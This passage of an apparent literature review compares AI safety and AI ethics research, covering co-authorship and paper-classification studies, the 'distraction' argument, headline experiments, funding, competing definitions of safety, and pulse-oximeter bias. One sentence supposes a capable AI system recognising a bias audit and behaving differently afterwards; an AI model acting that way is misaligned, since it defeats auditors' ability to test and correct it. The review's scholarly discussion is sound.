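| Steps in the chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If field labels were assigned at random, five steps would connect an expected 21.5% of the pairs that cross between fields. The real figure is 16.9%, which suggests some separation. Yet at both five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some of the distance between the fields therefore exists because ethics researchers are not closely connected to one another.

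### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers in the two fields write about each other. They collected 1,775 papers published at FAccT and AIES since 2018, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints, because safety researchers often don't publish at conferences.

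They had a language model read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The combinations give four categories, which cover the 3,536 papers whose full text was available:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
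|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but their scores cannot be used to tell whether researchers refused. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, even if its topic gave the researchers no reason to mention it. For example, a paper that measured how often speech recognition fails Black speakers, without mentioning AI safety, would count as disengaged even if safety researchers later used the results. 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Another 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers mention it but still count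 as disengaged, often because they only cite it in passing.

The study also has no scores for another pair of neighbouring fields, so it is difficult to say whether 95.4% is unusual. Most computer vision papers probably don't discuss the positions of robotics researchers either, and that wouldn't usually be called a schism.

The smaller categories are more informative, although their scoring was less reliable than one would like. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all those the model had first placed in the three rare categories. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

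Subject to that caution, 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers confront the other field, while 21 ethics papers and 38 safety papers try to bridge the two. People who engage with the other field mostly argue about values and governance. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that don't engage with the other field. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust, but 20% of the disengaged papers do.

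Many failures that belong to both fields are engineering problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both communities study distribution shift, with safety researchers looking at how it lowers a system's performance and ethics researchers at how it affects fairness. A detector trained on too few pictures of children could interest both groups, but papers on the relationship between the fields are seldom about training detectors.

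### Which harms the papers mention

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) asked whose injuries AI safety researchers write about. They argue that these researchers claim to protect humanity while leaving racism, and anti-Black racism in particular, for others to study. They collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used language models to classify each one from its title and abstract. A second, more detailed pass confirmed 2,182 papers as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the sharpest increase between 2023 and 2024.

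Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, compared with 442 of the ethics papers. Six of the eight mention it only as a dataset attribute, and none of the safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The definitions explain part of this result. Silva and Oduro count research as safety if it tries to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse or loss of control. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one AI companies use in their safety frameworks. They classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge that "race research is classified as ethics" is therefore partly true by definition, and they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the label.

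Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety research, 8 mention race. This count depends on the rules used to sort the papers. If most papers on racist chatbots are classified as ethics research, few of the remaining safety papers will mention race.

The papers' vocabulary is better evidence. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers in which race was a central or substantial topic, and used the model to record, separately from the class, whether each abstract described the racial harm in the language of safety or of ethics. Only three used safety language, alone or alongside ethics language. This supports the claim that researchers seldom call racial harm a safety problem, but it doesn't establish what kind of harm they studied. If a medical tool missed illness more often in Black patients, the researchers would probably write about "bias", and the model would label this ethics language even though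 patients could die. The 254 papers also exclude any that the first pass classified as work on reliability, which might include papers about faulty detectors.

The third measure, where the papers appeared, depends least on how safety is defined. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers in the study but 139 of the 254 papers about race. The four large machine learning conferences published 76.5% of all papers and only 30 of the 254. Just 63 safety papers appeared at the ethics conferences, so researchers who study racial harm and those who study safety mostly present their work in different places. The counts don't show why. Authors may prefer an audience that knows the subject, or reviewers elsewhere may reject their papers.

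Silva and Oduro also found 1,882 of the safety papers from Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study in their own data. Under the narrower definition, only 27.3% of these counted as safety, while 31.0% counted as reliability or explanation, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. The two teams agreed much more on ethics, where 81.1% of the papers kept their label. Many of the people Roytburg and Miller call safety researchers may therefore do little work on misalignment or loss of control, and their distance from ethics researchers is weak evidence about the dispute over catastrophic risk.

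### The distraction argument

Most of the quarrel between the two fields, which became public with the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, is about attention. The distraction argument is that because grants, news coverage and legislators' time are limited, devoting more of them to a possible AI catastrophe leaves less for the discrimination, surveillance and misinformation that AI already causes. The people who suffer these harms, who are often poor or belong to minorities, then have to wait while others prepare for a danger that may never arrive.

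*Nature*'s editors made this case in June 2023. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", they wrote, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The UK House of Lords later took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although they did not rule out a catastrophe.

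Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the steps in the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harm. Critics say that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The critics infer the loss of attention from these effects.

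Swoboda and colleagues doubt both the claimed effects of extinction fears and the conclusion that these fears take attention from present harms. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. If politicians worried more about extinction, they might regulate companies more strictly in general, which could also reduce present harms.

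These replies work well against the claim that attention to existential risk is the main reason present harms go unaddressed, but less well against the claim that it contributes. The Californian example is also weaker now, because Newsom signed SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in September 2025. Silva and Oduro cite it, along with a New York law, as evidence that politicians have moved from present harms towards catastrophic ones. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might put effort into cleaning the training data, which on some accounts would do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

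The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole conflict rests "mostly on misunderstandings". Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, traces it to the assumption that the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and resources. Suppose A is the attention that goes to AI safety, B is the attention that goes to AI ethics, and C is the total. Then any change in B is the change in C minus the change in A:

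ΔB = ΔC − ΔA

If the total amount of attention is fixed, any attention that safety gains comes from ethics. But warnings about catastrophe might also interest people who had never thought about AI's effects on society, which would increase the total. Ethics gains attention whenever the total grows by more than the amount going to safety does. In a 2024 draft of the chapter, Häggström wrote that whether this happens was an unanswered empirical question, and pointed to early signs that AI ethics had gained both attention and resources during 2023.

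Häggström, who identifies more with the safety side, also noticed that ethics researchers often ask safety researchers to step back, while the reverse is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of 26 confrontational ethics papers against 6 from safety fits this pattern. The imbalance doesn't show which side is right, since people who think they are losing attention have more reason to complain.

Häggström suggests that the deeper disagreement is over whether the existential risk is real. Moving resources away from an imaginary risk is obviously sensible, but silence about a real one would be dangerous. That seems right but incomplete, and "misunderstandings" is too strong a word, because two people can agree that both kinds of risk are real and still disagree about how to divide a budget.

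### Whether ethics research has shrunk

Silva and Oduro's data don't show that growth in safety research crowded out ethics research. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. Over the same years, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, so the share that safety gained came mostly from other subjects.

Silva and Oduro report that ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences by 2025. But their own totals imply an average of about 4.1% at those conferences over the six years, so any fall was from an unusually high year. Safety could still have taken some attention from ethics even if ethics kept a steady share, because ethics research might have grown faster if safety had not become so popular with students and employers.

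It is also unclear how much of the new safety research concerns catastrophe. Of the safety papers, 72% are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about biological risks, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems. Some work on these topics appears in preprints and company reports, which Silva and Oduro did not count. At these conferences, though, fairness researchers compete for space mainly with people who study how language models work and how they fail.

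### Do extinction headlines make people worry less about bias?

The best experimental test of the distraction argument concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

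Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

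The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. For the distraction argument, the important question is what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
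|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| They would matter a lot | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would matter a lot | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

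The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That drop just missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group in that experiment, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

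This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* describes an earlier student survey with a similar result. Häggström reports that students who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethics problems.

Other research suggests that warnings about extinction don't hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

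But the distraction argument is about scarcity, as when a foundation with one grant left can't fund both applicants. The main results of the experiments come from ratings, which don't force that choice, since a participant can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten. The experiments also measured people's answers soon after they had read a few headlines, which may have little to do with the effects of years of news coverage.

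The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats them only as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Money and policy time

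The available funding figures are incomplete. The Ford Foundation is a major supporter of AI ethics organisations, and its grants to two of the best known grew after the warnings about extinction in spring 2023. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI but gave no timetable.

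These grants make an immediate collapse in funding for AI ethics look unlikely. They provide little evidence about slower effects, since foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. Both organisations also have famous founders, so a small group that audits welfare software in one city might have fared differently.

This research contains no comparable funding totals for the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study and listed its influence as an open question. Silva and Oduro blame the rise of AI safety partly on "political and monetary influence", but they counted papers rather than money. A proper comparison would need several years of spending by foundations, governments and companies, sorted by a single definition of each field. The choice of definition would matter a great deal, because two research teams agreed on barely a quarter of one set of safety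 papers. Even if budgets rose in both fields, the comparison would not show whether ethics would have received more money if donors had worried less about extinction.

Policymakers' time is even harder to measure, but it is probably closer to a fixed pool than public concern is. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis, arguing that international meetings suit global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. That may be a good reason, but the summit still favored one subject over another. To find out how often such choices go against present harms, researchers would need records of the options that were rejected, such as applications a foundation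 turned down or hearings a committee dropped to make room for others.

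## Which definitions of AI safety include unequal harm?

Research teams disagree about which papers count as AI safety partly because they define safety differently. Under some definitions, a failure that hurts one group more than another is a safety problem, and under others it isn't. Four examples make the differences easier to see:

- A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, reads too high on dark skin. Hospital software relies on the reading and fails to flag a patient who needs oxygen.
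- A car's pedestrian detector misses 1% of adults and 3% of children.
- A hiring screen gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.
- An image-captioning program insults the people in a photograph because of their race.

### Any harm, catastrophe or engineering

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so research counts to the extent that it uses methods such as identifying hazards and estimating their risks.

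These conceptions define a research field, so a failure counts as a safety problem if research on preventing it would belong to that field. The Safety Conception covers all four examples because Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly include bias and representational harms.

The Catastrophic Conception does not include unequal harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* takes an extreme version of it, calling an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a machine certain to kill a million people would be safe. The standard is this lenient because the post follows Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in leaving any survivors.

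The Engineering Conception is harder to apply. An engineer could use hazard analysis on any of the four examples, and some researchers want safety engineering to cover both bias and extreme risks. But safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on harm to health, property and the environment, which includes harm from the oximeter and the detector but usually not from the hiring screen or the caption.

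Fearnley and Habli (2025) take this traditional meaning as their baseline in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They find that people now use "safety" for milder harms, such as low mood after using a chatbot, and for new kinds of harm, including biased hiring tools and loss of control over a superintelligent system. The objection that fairness is a recent addition to safety may therefore apply to existential risk too. However, extinction would involve many deaths, which engineers have always counted, whereas a lost job is a different kind of harm.

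### The argument for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Their argument doesn't depend on how people currently use the words "AI safety". They ask which definition would be the most useful one to have, and reason roughly as follows:

1. A good definition should explain why the central topics in AI safety belong together, and adopting it should help to reduce harm from AI.
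2. The aim of preventing harm connects topics as different as philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs.
3. Narrower definitions leave out central topics. Most research on making models robust or interpretable concerns existing models and has no special link to catastrophe, while philosophical work on power-seeking isn't engineering.
4. A broader definition would add research that isn't about harm, and nothing would then unite the field.
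5. A field that chooses projects and expert advisers only by how much harm they are likely to prevent will prevent more harm than a field that rules some of them out in advance.
6. The Safety Conception is therefore the best definition for both purposes.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, gives some support to the claim that narrow definitions leave out central topics. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. But the review's search terms included "robust", and it left out the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety, both of which made this result more likely.

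A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could also accept that researchers on different problems share tools. Cancer researchers use cell cultures that are just as useful for studying other diseases, yet cancer research is still a coherent field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a stronger example. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, so a researcher who studied only the bomb-making instructions could miss a remedy already found for hate speech.

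The claim that a field open to every project would prevent more harm is the most important one for policy, but it is weaker than it looks. It compares narrow fields, which exclude some projects from the start, with an ideal broad field in which funders rank projects purely on merit, and changing a definition wouldn't make funders impartial. The comparison also counts only the harm that one field prevents. Safety researchers can leave the hiring screen to AI ethics researchers if those researchers are already working on it.

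Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that labels affect who gets heard. Politicians who think of bias researchers as outsiders to AI safety may not consult them about AI safety laws. The narrow definition that Silva and Oduro used also determines which risks companies act on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that two teams could run nearly identical experiments on the same model, but under the Catastrophic Conception only the team that linked its results to more powerful future systems would be doing safety research. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

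### How bad does a harm have to be?

Many engineers don't treat every unwanted result as a harm. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing the risk and uncertainty of harmful events, and counts an event as harmful only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk here means the expected severity, calculated from known probabilities. Uncertainty (strictly, epistemic uncertainty) means the engineer doesn't know the probabilities but could in principle learn more about them.

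Uncertainty matters most for groups that rarely appear in the data. If testers show the detector 20 children and it detects them all, they still know very little about how often it misses children, because a detector that misses one child in ten would pass the same test about 12% of the time. Testing thousands of children would reduce the uncertainty, which is part of making the system safe under Varshney's definition.

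Varshney placed medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing above the threshold for harm, and video compression, the choice of news stories and speech transcription below it. But the same transcription software can be on either side of the threshold, depending on whether a shopper or a nurse is using it.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applied the definition to loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but the decisions less fair, because surnames there indicate religion and caste. The paper discussed this as a safety issue. It excluded biased adverts that show some people lower-paid jobs, on the grounds that the harm was delayed and only hypothetical. Software that screens job applicants is closer to the loan case, since a rejection has an immediate effect.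 But the distinction is thin, because a woman who never sees a job advert also loses the job.

They also turned a fairness criterion into a safety margin. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than its expected load, and in a similar spirit Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed a limit on the extra risk that a protected group may face:

Risk of harm to the protected group / Risk of harm to everyone else ≤ 5/4

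The limit comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot discrimination in hiring. If children are the protected group and every miss is equally dangerous, the ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3, so the detector fails.

However, the formula they printed mistakenly adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. Suppose 9,000 adults and 1,000 children walk in front of cars, and the detector misses 90 adults and 30 children. The formula gives a ratio of one third, so the detector passes, even though it is three times as likely to miss a child as an adult. Their text makes clear that they meant to compare the risk to each member of a group.

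In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose extending traditional safety engineering to psychological harm, which they define broadly enough to include frustration and sadness. They would call a system unsafe only if the risk of such harm were unacceptable. They would leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, because these develop slowly, depend on politics and culture, and are too hard to assess with existing methods. That is a reasonable worry about democracy, but discrimination in a hiring screen is much easier to test for, since an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the scores.

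The insulting caption counts under this definition if it distresses someone. Discrimination alone doesn't make the hiring screen count, but the distress it causes might. Fearnley and colleagues suppose that people suffered psychologically when software wrongly flagged them as being in debt, and rejected applicants could suffer in the same way. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) explicitly include such cases, listing bias among the emotional harms they want AI safety to address.

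Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks. They call a medical system with embedded biases unsafe even if it is secure against data breaches. A hiring screen that an employer deliberately set up to reject women would fit neither definition well, because the employer would intend the harm and nobody would be attacking the system.

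### Counting who gets hurt

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that safety should depend partly on who bears the risk. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and concentrates on injuries from malfunctions. It might not cover a detector that works as designed but detects small people poorly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, fills this gap by covering technical limitations and incomplete requirements. But companies tend to assess hazards one at a time, so they could approve each one without noticing that the same people bear most of the risk.

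Companies also compare automated cars with human drivers, and call the cars safe if they cause less harm overall. Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 1,000 people used to die each year, including 200 pedestrians, 500 would now die, including 400 pedestrians. All the benefit would go to people in cars.

Koopman and Widen define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include limits on total risk and on how that risk falls on different people. They redefine risk as the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. Their notes on the definition include inequitable patterns, such as the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people. A single crash might look minor by itself but still matter as part of such a pattern.

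One of Koopman and Widen's real cases comes from San Francisco, where 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that the fire department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is weak evidence that the cars drove worse there. As they acknowledge, the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so robotaxis would probably encounter crews more often there anyway. They object that companies kept testing in a vulnerable neighbourhood despite this.

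The table applies each definition to the four examples. "Yes" means the failure counts as a safety problem, although a system with a small enough risk of it could still be acceptable.

| Definition | Oximeter | Detector | Hiring screen | Caption | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any harm from AI counts |
| Catastrophic Conception | No | No | No | No | The harm must be catastrophic |
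| Traditional safety engineering | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | The harm must be to health, property or the environment |
| Varshney | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not | The cost to people must be severe and fairly immediate |
| Fearnley and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only for distress | Yes, if it causes distress | The harm must be physical or psychological |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If unintended | If unintended | Nobody must have intended the harm |
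| Koopman and Widen | Yes | Yes | If stakeholders set a limit | If stakeholders set a limit | Losses and patterns of loss both count |

Koopman and Widen wrote their definitions for vehicles, so their entries for the hiring screen and the caption extend those definitions beyond their original scope. They suggest that the definitions could inform work on other systems.

The oximeter and the detector count as safety problems under nearly every definition, but mostly because they can injure people, and they would count even if they failed equally often for everyone. Comparing the detector with a hypothetical second one that misses 1.2% of both adults and children shows whether a definition also counts the inequality. Among the same 9,000 adults and 1,000 children, the second detector misses 108 adults and 12 children, so both detectors miss 120 people. If every miss is equally dangerous, someone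 who looks only at total harm has no reason to prefer either detector. The second does better under Varshney and Alemzadeh's limit on the ratio, and could also do better under a constraint of the kind Koopman and Widen propose.

### The case for a narrower field

Supporters of a narrow definition can point to scale. A faulty detector might kill dozens of people before its maker fixes it, whereas a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a billion people amounts to a million expected deaths. They can also argue that people can learn from smaller failures and fix them, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. Koopman and Widen describe a US investigation into driving-automation software after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were hurt and one died. The investigation eventually led to a recall.

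Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition still allows researchers to put catastrophe first. If work on catastrophe would prevent the most harm, researchers who rank projects by merit will choose it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect it wouldn't prevent the most harm, but offer no estimate. This is a good answer to the argument from scale, but it should worry fairness researchers, because if the two are wrong about the ranking, the hiring screen could officially count as a safety problem and still get no money.

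Catastrophic risk may also be neglected, at least at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, and an extra researcher can often achieve more in a small field. But this is a reason to study any overlooked problem, including how well a detector performs on children if nobody else has measured it.

The technical problems can also differ. An auditor can find bias in a simple hiring screen by comparing its scores, because the screen will behave the same way after the test. A more capable system might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. But this is an argument for specialists within AI safety, just as medicine includes cardiologists alongside other doctors.

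Another argument for a narrower definition concerns responsibility. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Yudkowsky wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' loan decisions fair. Albergotti compares the broad definition to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and for keeping laid-off workers employed. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli think that even an imperfect boundary between safety and ethics could help settle who is responsible for what.

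This argument works well for the hiring screen, which an employment lawyer may understand better than a safety engineer does. It works less well for the detector, because the engineers who must stop the car from hitting people can also collect more pictures of children. If a company gives "safety" and "fairness" to separate teams, each may assume that the other is handling the problem.

A narrow definition can also help a company avoid responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls how the car industry once discussed safety in terms of drivers and roads, which manufacturers didn't control, until Ralph Nader drew attention to the cars. It argues that AI safety should likewise focus on harms happening now, which fall disproportionately on marginalised people. That definition would also be narrow, with the opposite priorities from Yudkowsky's, and it would be just as hard to justify leaving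 out other serious harms.

Some of the disagreement is about political strategy. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that early work on racial and gender bias in language models made it easier for the Trump administration and technology companies to dismiss AI safety, along with fears about unemployment and extinction, as "wokeness". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry about the reverse, that people who doubt predictions of extinction will resist safety measures if they associate safety with those predictions. Both effects are plausible, but neither source measures the size of the effect it describes.

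### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Discrimination can wrong people without harming them in any measurable way. Suppose the hiring screen rejects a woman because of her gender, and she then finds a better job that she would otherwise have missed. She is better off, but the employer still treated her unfairly. A researcher who looked only for harm might find nothing to fix.

One answer is to count unfair treatment itself as a harm. The Safety Conception would then cover her case, and the detector that misses adults and children equally often might do less harm than the original even though both miss 120 people. But engineers would have to decide how severe an unfair rejection is compared with an injury, and Varshney's threshold gives them no way to compare them.

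Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that their definition has limits. They say questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people already harmed. Explaining a decision to a rejected applicant, so that she can challenge it, may be worthwhile even if it prevents no future harm. They also mention an unresolved debate over whether anyone can measure fairness, which affects how much fairness research could count as harm reduction. They allow a project to belong to several fields, so even on their account AI ethics would keep some work of its own. Their proposal to merge company teams therefore carries a risk, because managers who judged a merged team by the harm it prevented might cut the work on explanations and appeals.

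Measuring harm also requires deciding whose losses matter. Varshney and Alemzadeh noticed this in the Indian loan project, where applicants wanted approval, the lender wanted repayment and society wanted fair treatment of religious groups and castes. An engineer has to choose between these aims or weigh them before calculating any risk. Koopman and Widen leave such choices to stakeholders. In San Francisco, the stakeholders would include the robotaxi companies and the residents of the Tenderloin, who have much less influence over where the companies test their cars.

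Reducing a performance gap sometimes makes matters worse. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that a less biased model can be a better tool for surveillance. If face recognition identifies members of a minority more accurately, the police may wrongly arrest fewer of them but find it easier to track all of them, so whether the police should have the system depends on more than its accuracy.

In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety broadly to include threats to individuals, communities and vulnerable people as well as to humanity. Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that even this speech tied policy to the goal of "safe AI". A government with that goal might check whether a welfare office's software makes dangerous mistakes but never ask the people who depend on the office whether they want software making the decisions.

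## What happened when medical tools worked worse for some patients?

The pulse oximeter can injure people and also works worse for one group. It estimates within seconds how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. Measuring the true figure requires drawing blood from an artery, which is slower and hurts more.

An oximeter combines a sensor with a formula and need not involve machine learning, but hospital software relies on its readings. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, usually gives 3 points for an oxygen reading of 91% or below and 1 point for a reading of 94%. A 3 on any single measure should lead to an urgent review. A patient whose true oxygen level is 91% but whose oximeter reads 94% could miss that review, even if the software calculates the score correctly.

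### Why skin colour can change the reading

An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much comes out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than haemoglobin carrying oxygen, and less infrared. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, which briefly dims the light. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then compares the two results:

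R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

A higher R means less oxygen. A common textbook approximation sets the oxygen reading to 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.8 gives 90%. Manufacturers use their own curves, fitted to measurements from volunteers breathing low-oxygen air.

If melanin, the skin's main pigment, absorbed every wavelength of the red light equally, skin colour wouldn't affect the reading. Melanin doesn't pulse, so blocking half the light would halve both AC and DC and leave their ratio unchanged. One explanation for the error is that the red light covers a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more at the shorter end. The light that reaches the blood is then a slightly deeper red, which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less strongly. R falls, and the device overestimates the patient's oxygen. If R fell from 0.8 to 0.68, the reading would rise from 90% to 93%.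 Manufacturers could correct for this by fitting their curves to people with many skin tones, but a curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers would keep the error.

This would explain why the error tends to grow as oxygen falls, since the blood then contains more haemoglobin without oxygen. But Michael Lipnick and colleagues write, in an analysis reprinted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, that there is no consensus on how skin interacts with oximeters or why pigment seems to affect only some models.

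### Hidden low oxygen

Pulse oximeters can be less accurate in people with dark skin, a problem first reported nearly 40 years ago, according to Lipnick and colleagues. In 2005, Philip Bickler and colleagues tested healthy volunteers in a laboratory and found that some oximeters overestimated oxygen in people with dark skin. The devices came from three established makers, Nellcor, Novametrix and Nonin, according to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*. Bickler and colleagues later found the largest overestimates when true saturation was below 80%, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*.

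The problem became widely known during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2020, the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas published an essay on how the pulse oximeter "encodes racial bias". That December, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the claim on hospital records. They paired oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. Among oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which are fairly reassuring, they counted how often the blood test showed a true saturation below 88%, which doctors call occult (hidden) hypoxemia.

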